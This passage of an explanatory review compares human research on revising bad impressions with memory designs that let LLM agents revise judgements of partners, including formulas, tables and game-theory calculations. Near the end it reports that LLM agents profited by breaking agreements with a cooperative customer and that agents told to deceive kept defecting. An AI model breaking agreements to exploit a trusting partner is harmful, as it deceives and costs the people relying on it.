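A summary can also form much sooner. In Sherman and Klein's second experiment, students read about either one or six acts for each trait, and the acts were more striking, such as visiting a sick friend in hospital. Judging Bob did not reliably speed up recall in either group, which suggests that a single clear act had been enough to form a summary. Another psychologist, Keenan, had suggested that people with eight acts to consult might activate each one too weakly to speed up recall, but that can't explain the same result after only one act. Klein, Sherman and Loftus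 later revised their account in *The role of episodic and semantic memory in the development of trait self-knowledge* (1996), after finding that people have some summary knowledge of their own traits even with little experience to base it on.

The students took 3.8 seconds to judge Bob after one striking act per trait, but only 2.2 seconds after six. The time they took to define a word fell much less, from 3.1 to 2.7 seconds. Sherman and Klein explain this by saying that people keep revising their summary of a person as they learn of new acts, which makes the summary easier to recall. In Smallville, by contrast, a judgement becomes easier to retrieve whenever the agent recalls it, even if the agent has learned nothing new.

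These experiments support the idea that people, too, store judgements apart from events. However, they provide little evidence about grudges, because both traits were favourable and none of the acts contradicted them. The faster answers show that later acts made the summary easier to retrieve, but they do not show whether a contrary act would have changed it.

### Why bad reputations are hard to lose

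In 1986 Myron Rothbart and Bernadette Park examined how much evidence people think it takes to establish that someone has a favourable or unfavourable trait, and how much to overturn that conclusion. *The confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts revisited*, by Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone, summarises their finding that positive traits are hard to confirm and easy to disconfirm, while negative traits are the opposite. Bob would need to act fairly on many days to be called trustworthy, but a few unfair days would be enough to lose that reputation. These are beliefs about how much evidence is needed, so they don't directly show how people would revise their opinion of Bob as they watched him.

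Tausch and colleagues found that the difference was strong for traits of warmth but smaller or absent for traits of competence. This matters for comparisons with agents because experiments on agents often mix both kinds of trait. The judgement "Bob is untrustworthy" is about his intentions, but the unreliable teammate in the escape-room game only gave wrong answers to puzzles.

The difference may reflect how common good and bad acts are. Moore, Behrends and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of the Baserate Frequency of Correspondent Behavior and Trait Stereotypes*, found that the frequency of a behaviour shapes what people expect of someone with the corresponding trait, and so how much evidence they require. Suppose trustworthy people keep shared money 2% of the time and untrustworthy people 30% of the time. One day of keeping it multiplies the odds that Bob is untrustworthy by

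$$\frac{0.30}{0.02} = 15$$

A day of sharing divides those odds by only 0.98/0.70, or 1.4. Bob would need about eight good days to cancel one bad day, since 1.4 to the power of eight is nearly 15. Even a fair observer would need to see that many, so the slow recovery of a reputation doesn't prove bias in either people or agents.

Rarity may not explain everything. In *Bad is stronger than good*, a broad review, Baumeister and colleagues (2001) conclude that bad impressions form faster than good ones and are more resistant to contrary evidence. They also report that bad events still have stronger effects than good ones when researchers control for how informative and noticeable the events are.

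### Bad impressions that stay uncertain

In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) asked participants to predict whether a "decider" would accept extra money for giving another person additional painful electric shocks. Participants then learned what the decider had chosen. A formula generated the choices so that the bad decider required only £0.43 per shock and the good one £2.40. To make good and bad conduct equally informative, the researchers matched the two sequences of choices so that an ideal statistical learner would learn about both deciders equally fast.

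In the first study, 38 people each watched 50 choices by each decider. On scales from 0 to 100, their final niceness ratings were 43 for the bad decider and 79 for the good one. Their average uncertainty was 29 about the bad decider and 21 about the good one. In a second study with 163 people, the uncertainty ratings were 33 for the bad decider and 24 for the good one. The bad decider's niceness ratings also changed more from one rating to the next, by 9.8 points compared with 7.9 for the good decider.

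Siegel and colleagues explain the link between doubt and change with a model in which the revision of a belief μ depends on both the uncertainty σ and the prediction error δ, which measures how far the latest choice differed from what the person expected:

$$\Delta\mu \propto \sigma\,\delta$$

If a good deed by Bob surprises two people equally, the one who was less sure that he was bad will revise that opinion more. Under the model, being less sure doesn't have to make that person less careful with Bob in the meantime. When participants could entrust money to the deciders, they gave the bad one only about half as much as the good one.

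The greater uncertainty seems to come from judging someone morally bad, not from poor impressions in general. Participants who predicted the scores of weak and strong basketball players were about equally sure of both. But when 189 people judged both the morals and basketball skill of two deciders who played about equally well, they were slightly less certain of the bad decider's skill too (an uncertainty of 29 against 27). Surprise at the bad decider's choices probably doesn't explain the difference, because a separate group of 30 people expected most people to behave about halfway between the two deciders.

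### Does this contradict the earlier research?

In their last main study, Siegel and colleagues tested how niceness ratings change when conduct changes. Each of 364 participants watched one decider make 30 choices, followed by six that were consistently kinder or crueller than before. Ratings changed by an average of 19 points for bad deciders and 15 for good ones. The average change was 22 points when conduct worsened and 11 when it improved.

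The published averages are enough for a rough estimate of all four results. Bad and good deciders who worsened did not differ significantly, so both must have lost about 22 points. If the groups were about equal in size, that leaves the following:

| | Bad decider | Good decider |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct improved | about 16 points | about 8 points |
| Conduct worsened | about 22 points | about 22 points |

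Siegel and colleagues emphasise the top row, in which a bad decider who improved gained more than a good one who improved. Part of that difference could arise because a good decider's rating is already high and has less room to rise. Comparing the bad decider who improved with the good one who worsened is more revealing. Both ended with the same average level of conduct after equal changes in opposite directions, but the first one's rating rose by about 16 points and the second one's fell by about 22. People revised bad impressions readily, but less than they revised good ones after a decline.

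The two lines of research therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Rothbart and Park's result concerns how much evidence people require, and everyday evidence is rarely balanced. Siegel and colleagues gave people balanced evidence and measured how firmly they held the resulting belief. Todorov's (2018) commentary on their study, *Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive*, combines the two findings: a single immoral act is often enough for people to condemn someone, but they remain less certain of that judgement than of a favourable one.

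Findings conflict somewhat on how easily a person can regain trust. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* cites research in which people lowered good opinions more readily than they raised bad ones. One explanation is that a kind act can serve a hidden, manipulative purpose. Siegel and colleagues studied only mild wrongs, and they caution that people may respond differently to assault or murder. Their participants were also onlookers who saw every choice, so they couldn't avoid someone they disliked and miss the chance to learn more about them, as people do in Denrell's argument.

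Experience may also make people less open to forgiving. *Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior* reports that men in prison were also less certain about a bad decider than a good one, but the gap was smaller among those exposed to more violence.

### People and agents compared

The human column below summarises experiments, while the agent column describes how Smallville's software works, so the two are not results from the same test.

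| | People | Agents with Smallville's reflection step |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a judgement** | Often each new act, as the person observes it | A total of importance ratings, most of which may come from unrelated events |
| **Whether doubt is kept** | People report doubt, and more of it about bad character | Only if the model writes it into the sentence |
| **Whether the judgement fades** | It often changes with acquaintance, but these experiments were too short to measure fading | The wording stays the same, and each recall restores its recency |
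| **Whether events remain available** | People can recall some of them but consult them less as they learn more | The program keeps every record, but may not put it in the prompt |

The difference in doubt probably matters most for grudges. In Siegel and colleagues' model, a person has both an opinion of Bob and a degree of uncertainty about it, and the uncertainty determines how far the next good deed changes the opinion. An agent's stored judgement that "Bob is untrustworthy" records only the opinion. A language model given that sentence has little basis for weighting Bob's latest move unless the prompt also includes his earlier ones. Kwon's experiments suggest that agents can respond to doubt when it is written down, although those experiments concerned access rights, not character.

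A person who judges on-line can adjust an opinion of Bob on the day he shares the money, but a Smallville agent may not write a new judgement of him until much later. If it meets Bob in the meantime, its old judgement of him may be the only one in its prompt. Agents with running summaries avoid this delay, but their judgements may still be distorted in other ways. For example, the escape-room agents seemed more suspicious of a partner whose two failures came close together.

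It is harder to compare whether judgements fade with time. Kammrath, Ames and Scholer point out that people's impressions commonly change as they get to know each other, and sometimes reverse dramatically. But these changes come from further contact, so they don't show whether a person's distrust would weaken after a year without it. Smallville's recency score falls with time, but this only makes a sentence harder to retrieve. If the agent recalls "Bob is untrustworthy" a year later, the judgement is as severe as when the model wrote it.

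Agents have an advantage in the last row of the table because software can keep an exact record of events that people would forget. But people may make better use of what they remember. In later experiments on people's judgements of themselves and their mothers, using a trait summary made it easier to recall episodes that contradicted it. Someone who thinks "Bob is usually mean" might therefore also remember the day he was generous. Smallville's retrieval formula ranks records by recency, importance and relevance, with no added weight for records that contradict a judgement.

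### Reading human lessons from a simulated grudge

People can use a conclusion about someone's character without revisiting the conduct behind it, and a reflection step lets an AI agent do the same. The step may also imitate people's readiness to generalise from one striking act. But it does not by itself reproduce the uncertainty that helps people revise a bad impression, or their ability to update that impression with each new act.

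A lasting grudge in a simulated town is therefore weak evidence that people in the same situation would hold one. Simulated agents might also forgive a real offender too quickly if they over-reacted to a partner's latest actions, as the newer models in Akke and colleagues' biochemical experiments did to fresh results.

Researchers could test whether memory design causes a feud by comparing versions of the same simulation that use raw history, running summaries or reflections. If the feud appears only with reflections, the memory design is the likely cause, and the result is weak evidence about people. If it appears in all three versions, it may come from the situation itself, since mutual retaliation and avoidance can prolong a conflict however the parties store the past. Such a finding is more likely to apply to people because it depends less on how memory works. The underlying model could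 still be the cause, though, since all three versions would share it.

Siegel and colleagues' task would allow a more direct comparison. Agents with and without reflections could watch the same deciders as the human participants, then rate how nice each decider seemed and how uncertain they were about that rating. If the reflecting agents changed their ratings less than people did when a bad decider improved, simulations built on those agents would probably exaggerate how long grudges last.

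## How can agents keep their judgements open to revision?

The sentence "Bob is untrustworthy" doesn't show how certain the judgement is, so designers who want an agent to revise it have to add something. Some attach a number that new evidence can raise or lower. Others make the agent predict Bob's next move, or link the judgement to the events it was based on. Most tests of these designs involve facts, tasks or opponents in games rather than a partner's character.

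### Keeping more than one conclusion

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores several candidate conclusions about the same question, each with its own probability. After an online service times out, for example, the memory keeps both the conclusion that the service has failed and the possibility that it was only busy.

A language model reads each new observation, names the conclusions it supports and rates the strength of that support, Δ, from 0 to 1. A new conclusion starts with a probability *p* between 0.7 and 0.9. Further support raises it by a rule called noisy-OR:

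$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\big(1 - (1 - p)(1 - \Delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

The cap of 0.99 prevents certainty. If an observation supports a rival conclusion instead, *p* drops to 0.25 and the program archives the old value. The probabilities of rival conclusions don't have to add up to 1. Applied to the five days on which Bob divided money with the agent, with Δ set at 0.7 throughout, the rules give:

| Day | Bob's conduct | "Bob is fair" | "Bob is unfair" |
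|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared | 0.70 | not stored |
| 2 | Shared | 0.91 | not stored |
| 3 | Kept the money | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 4 | Shared | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Shared | 0.93 | 0.25 |

Bob recovers quickly mainly because the rule gives so much weight to the latest event. If he had kept the money on day five instead of day three, the agent would have ended with 0.25 for "fair" and 0.70 for "unfair", even though he would still have had four good days and one bad one. The rule lowers "fair" to 0.25 whether the old conclusion was based on one observation or a hundred.

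Retrieval also differs from Smallville's. The program multiplies a record's relevance by a factor that shrinks with the time since new evidence last changed the record, so recalling "Bob is unfair" doesn't make that judgement easier to recall again. The agent sees up to four candidate conclusions together, with their probabilities.

In ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, agents with this memory completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best rival memory and 22.4% for no memory. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the same memory scored 42.4 for overlap with the correct answers. Mem0 scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it and 41.0 in its developers' report.

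When the researchers kept only the most likely conclusion, ALFWorld success fell to 28.7%. When they kept all the candidates but hid the probabilities, it fell only to 51.8%, so most of the benefit there came from seeing the alternatives. The probabilities mattered more on LoCoMo, where the score was 22.6 with one conclusion and 28.5 with several unweighted ones. But the single-conclusion version did worse than several ordinary memory systems that also store single conclusions, so these comparisons probably overstate the value of keeping alternatives.

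In the most relevant test, Liao and colleagues planted 102 wrong conclusions in the ALFWorld memory and then supplied a mix of valid and misleading observations. They report that their memory corrected nearly twice as many of these conclusions as one that stored a single conclusion, after an average of 4.75 updates. The mistakes concerned household actions, so the agents didn't have to consider whether a partner might be deceiving them.

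### Adding and subtracting evidence

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, take the revision itself away from the language model. The model extracts arguments from a conversation, a fixed formula combines them, and the model then has to speak in line with the result. The formula adds evidence for a proposition and subtracts evidence against it in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the proposition is true:

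$$L = \sum_i d_i \ln(1 + s_i w_i), \qquad S = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-L}} - 1$$

Here *d* is +1 for supporting evidence and −1 for opposing evidence, and *s* is its strength from 0 to 1. The weight *w* has one value, called anchoring, for the agent's initial evidence and another, called uptake, for all later evidence. The stance *S* runs from −1 (complete opposition) to +1 (complete support).

Take the proposition "Bob is trustworthy", and an agent that starts with two pieces of evidence against it: Bob kept some shared money, and he lied about it. Let every piece of evidence have strength 0.5, with anchoring at 1 and uptake at 0.4. The initial stance is −0.38. If Bob then behaves well ten times, the log-odds become

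$$L = -2\ln(1.5) + 10\ln(1.2) \approx 1.01$$

and the stance rises to 0.47. It turns positive after the fifth good act. With uptake at 1, it would turn positive after the third.

When a new claim closely resembles an earlier one on the same side, the engine keeps only the stronger of the two, so that repeated arguments do not count twice. This would prevent five reworded complaints about Bob from counting as five offences. But if the memory recorded each of his ten good acts as "Bob shared the money", the engine would count only one, and the stance would stop at −0.30. Software that judges partners has to distinguish a repeated report from a repeated event, for example by giving each event a date and number.

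The two weights had the intended effect. In debates about compulsory voting, GPT-4o mini agents that began strongly in favour ended at 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1 with an uptake of 0.2, and at −0.49 with an uptake of 1. The researchers also replayed the arguments that 2,495 people had received in online discussions and tried to predict their final opinions. The engine's typical error was 0.466 on the same scale, only slightly better than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody changed their mind.

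The formula imposes the stance on the agent, so the debates show that designers can control how fast an agent revises, but not that its revisions are right. Yang and colleagues also note that the stance doesn't capture trust in a speaker, so using the engine to judge Bob would be a new application.

### When the arithmetic helps

Probabilities add little if the evidence never conflicts. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a memory that revises probabilities with Bayes' rule, then replaced that rule with a simpler one, believing the latest statement. On 385 LoCoMo questions this made no real difference, because the conversations rarely contained contradictions between more and less reliable statements. A grading model accepted 72.5% of the answers with the simpler rule and 69.6% with Bayes' rule.

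This seems to conflict with the large losses that Liao and colleagues found on the same benchmark. One reason may be that Singh's simplified memory could still list every value it had recorded, whereas Liao and colleagues' memory kept only one conclusion. Removing that list reduced the performance of Singh's system more than removing Bayes' rule did.

Singh then wrote 60 scenarios with conflicting statements and had a model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording. "Confirmed" raised the estimate and "maybe" lowered it. The table shows how often each method identified the current truth:

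| Method | Confident statements usually true | Confident statements false, hedged ones true |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, weighted by reliability | 100% | 0% |
| Language model that reads every statement | 90% | 17% |
| Latest statement | 67% | 42% |
| Most frequent statement | 46% | 50% |

Weighting by reliability helps only when confidence is a sign of truth, because otherwise a rival could ruin Bob's reputation just by sounding sure.

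As a defence, Singh capped each statement's reliability at that of its source. In a simulation, 50 false statements from a distrusted source failed to overturn a belief based on four trusted ones. But the cap also blocked true corrections. When these came from a distrusted source, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. An agent that distrusts everything Bob says would ignore his honest explanation of day three along with his lies.

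### Guesses that can turn out wrong

*Hypothetical Minds* is an earlier design that judges a description of another agent by its predictions. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, extended Smallville's architecture with a module in which a language model guesses the other player's strategy, such as "Bob copies my previous move". Before each encounter, the model predicts what the player will do if the guess is right. The program then updates the guess's value *V*:

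$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

The reward *r* is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Once a guess's value *V* reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that guess. Four correct predictions in a row raise the value from 0 to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, so the agent starts using the guess after the fourth. Because *V* can't exceed 1, a single wrong prediction lowers any guess's value to 0.4 or less, and the agent stops relying on the guess until its value reaches 0.7 again. The program keeps testing up to five older guesses alongside new ones, and gives the model the best of them when it generates another.

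An agent can test the guess "Bob copies my previous move" by checking what Bob does next. If the agent cooperates and Bob then defects, the guess was wrong about that round. "Bob is untrustworthy" is hard to disprove, because a defection confirms it and a cooperative move might be a trick. It becomes testable only when the agent has to state what it expects Bob to do. If the agent predicts defection in every round and Bob cooperates ten times, the value of the guess falls from zero to −0.97. Describing Bob's strategy, as in the copying example, also lets the agent take its own moves into account.

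An agent that scores its predictions about others can't tell a reliable partner from a manipulative one who hasn't yet betrayed it, and it can't test a guess about someone it refuses to meet.

Cross and colleagues tested the module with and without some of its parts in a version of rock-paper-scissors. The full module earned good returns against every type of opponent, as did a version that scored its guesses but didn't use the best old ones to write new ones. Versions without scoring were less consistent. Keeping older guesses instead of only the latest one brought the largest gain, particularly against an opponent that always played the best reply to the agent's last move. A version that scored guesses but lacked the structured questions about the opponent's strategy struggled against opponents that never changed.

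In the prisoner's dilemma, the full system earned more than the other language-model agents. Against tit for tat, it earned the most of any system because it cooperated more consistently and forgave some defections. The other language-model agents got stuck in cycles of alternating defection. When two partners began by defecting, the full system defected against them until they cooperated, and then it cooperated too. One of the weaker agents had the same design without the module, which suggests that the module helped. But the detailed ablations covered only the competitive game, so they can't show that scoring predictions made the agent more forgiving. OPRE, a system trained by trial and error, earned more overall than the full system, partly because it moved around the game world more efficiently.

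Later designs mostly refine how agents raise or lower their confidence in a guess. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) weights each guess by how likely it makes the observed behaviour, so a very surprising move lowers a guess's weight more than a mildly surprising one. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a model writes its guesses as short computer programs and allows for some random deviation, so one odd move need not rule out a good guess. *SAGE* (2026) combines written guesses with probabilities for types of opponent, such as "conservative" or "greedy". *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) includes an instruction to give recent rounds more weight, in case the opponent has changed strategy.

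An agent can predict another agent's behaviour correctly and still respond badly, so *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) measures an agent's predictions, responses and payoff separately. For example, an agent might correctly predict that Bob will cooperate but defect anyway, to protect itself or to exploit him.

### Citations, contradictions and expiry dates

A designer can also keep the judgement as a sentence and control how the agent writes and uses it. Du describes a proposal to make the agent cite specific events for each reflection. If "Bob is untrustworthy" needed three separate examples, a single defection wouldn't be enough. Smallville has agents cite events but sets no minimum number. Even with a minimum, a model could cite three real defections and leave out thirty rounds of cooperation.

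Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested how useful such links are when the evidence changes. When a new fact replaces an old one, their system marks the old one as superseded, follows links to the conclusions that relied on it, and marks those for checking. For example, when a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, earlier restaurant suggestions need checking. In Bob's case, such a system could flag the judgement based on day three when it learns that he spent the money on a neighbour's medicine.

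The system answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Accuracy fell to 83% without a check for questions that assumed an outdated fact, and to 77% when old records weren't preserved. The links contributed little. When the program stopped following them, errors rose from three to 11, a difference that could be chance. But each case had only six old memories and the prompt had room for five records, so the prompt usually included the relevant evidence even when the program didn't follow links. The researchers also supplied the links, whereas an agent judging Bob would have to create them.

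A link from a belief to its source helps only if the agent uses it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes agents that can make a limited number of checks and have stored a belief that still points to its original source, although a later record has withdrawn it. An agent that doesn't check that belief never sees the correction.

Checking for contradictions takes judgement too, because two records about Bob can seem to conflict when both are true. "Bob shared on day five" doesn't contradict "Bob kept the money on day three", but it may contradict "Bob always keeps the money". In *TRACE* (2026), a scanner proposes pairs of statements that might conflict, and a verifier then reads the original observations in order and decides whether the later statement undermines the earlier one. On *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which later events make a memory outdated,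 models often retrieved the new evidence without acting on it, and the best model scored only 55.2%.

Expiry dates remain largely untested. Du recommends retiring reflections that no new evidence has confirmed, and calls such safeguards necessary but underdeveloped. Singh's system includes a gradual version, in which a belief drifts towards complete uncertainty when nothing updates it. With two possible conclusions and a retention factor λ per day, the probability after *t* days is

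$$p_t = \lambda^t p_0 + (1 - \lambda^t)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}$$

If λ is 0.9, a 90% belief that Bob is untrustworthy falls to 69% after a week and 52% after a month. None of Singh's experiments used this feature. It would give another chance to partners the agent has stopped meeting, including those who deserved to be avoided.

Sarker and colleagues tested a related method in one version of their negotiation experiment. After each game, the model counted good and bad acts, and a formula turned the counts into a trust score, giving older counts less weight. This method reliably identified the saboteur in every condition, though the best method overall varied between models. The saboteur never reformed, so the experiment didn't test whether giving older counts less weight helps a partner who does.

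With little extra effort, agents can also record the circumstances of an action, as in "Bob defected in rounds seven and eight, each time after I had defected". No experiment described here tests such notes about partners. The closest evidence comes from work on other subjects, where three changes each reduced some errors: Kwon's instruction to keep hedges, Nakayashiki's rewritten instructions for lessons, and the action logs that Dixit and colleagues added to reflection prompts.

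### When forgiveness costs too much

A judgement that is easy to revise is also easy to exploit. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, suppose Bob defects once against a cooperating agent, both then defect for a fixed number of rounds, and cooperation resumes. The table compares Bob's points over that period with what he would have earned by cooperating throughout:

| Rounds of distrust after the defection | Bob's points if he defects | Bob's points if he cooperates |
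|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 18 |

If the agent forgives at once, Bob gains by defecting. One round of distrust still leaves him no worse off than if he had cooperated. If he values each round at γ times the one before, two rounds deter him when γ + γ² is at least 1, which requires a γ of about 0.62 or more. A permanent grudge deters him when γ is at least 0.5. It therefore adds deterrence only against fairly impatient partners, those with γ between 0.5 and about 0.62, and it also punishes every accidental defection permanently.

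Quick revision is worst against a partner who never cooperates. An agent that keeps forgiving this partner scores 0 points per round instead of the 1 it would get by defecting, so it loses ten points over ten rounds. Against a partner who defects every other round, an agent that always cooperates averages 1.5 points per round. That is more than the 1 point it would get from constant mutual defection, but half the 3 points it would get if a firmer response made the partner cooperate.

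Giving a partner one more chance is usually cheap. Let *q* be the probability that Bob has reformed and *n* the number of rounds left. If he has reformed, he cooperates as long as the agent does, but defects for good after the agent defects. If the agent offers cooperation, it earns 3*n* with a reformed Bob and *n* − 1 with an unreformed one, because it loses the first round and then protects itself. If it stays distrustful, it earns *n* + 4 or *n*. Offering cooperation is better on average when

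$$q(2n - 4) > 1 - q, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{1}{2n - 3}$$

With ten rounds left, a 6% probability that Bob has reformed is enough to justify giving him another chance. With three left, the probability must be more than 33%, and with one or two left, the agent never gains by doing so. Quick revision does more harm than good when the relationship is nearly over, when reform is very unlikely, or when the agent offers so many new chances that Bob has no reason to reform.

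Exploitation is a real risk. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned high profits as suppliers partly by breaking agreements with a cooperative customer, in up to 42% of games. When the other side defected first, the language-model agents retaliated in at least 89.5% of games. *SODE* (2026) proposes detecting overly forgiving agents by comparing how often they cooperate after mutual cooperation with how often they cooperate after being exploited. If the two rates are similar, the agent is easy to exploit.

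### Telling a mistake from a betrayal

Forgiveness is safer if the agent can tell why Bob defected. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) compared agents that could exchange messages with agents that couldn't. Agents with neutral instructions were more likely to return to cooperation after mutual defection if they could exchange messages, with a probability of 0.22 rather than 0.09. Agents instructed to be deceptive kept defecting with or without messages, so a message alone doesn't prove good intentions.

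An apology is harder to fake when the offender has to give something up to make it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), researchers forced one player to betray the other in round six. The victim retaliated immediately, then cooperated again in round seven, when the researchers had the offender make a conciliatory move.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Bob could apologise for defecting by cooperating for one round while the agent defects. He would earn 5 points from the defection and 0 from the apology, one less than the 6 he would have earned by cooperating throughout, so a patient Bob couldn't gain by betraying the agent and then apologising. The agent could store this condition for forgiveness with its judgement: "Bob defected in round five. Cooperate again once he has cooperated while I defected." It would then keep the warning and know what evidence should end its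 distrust.
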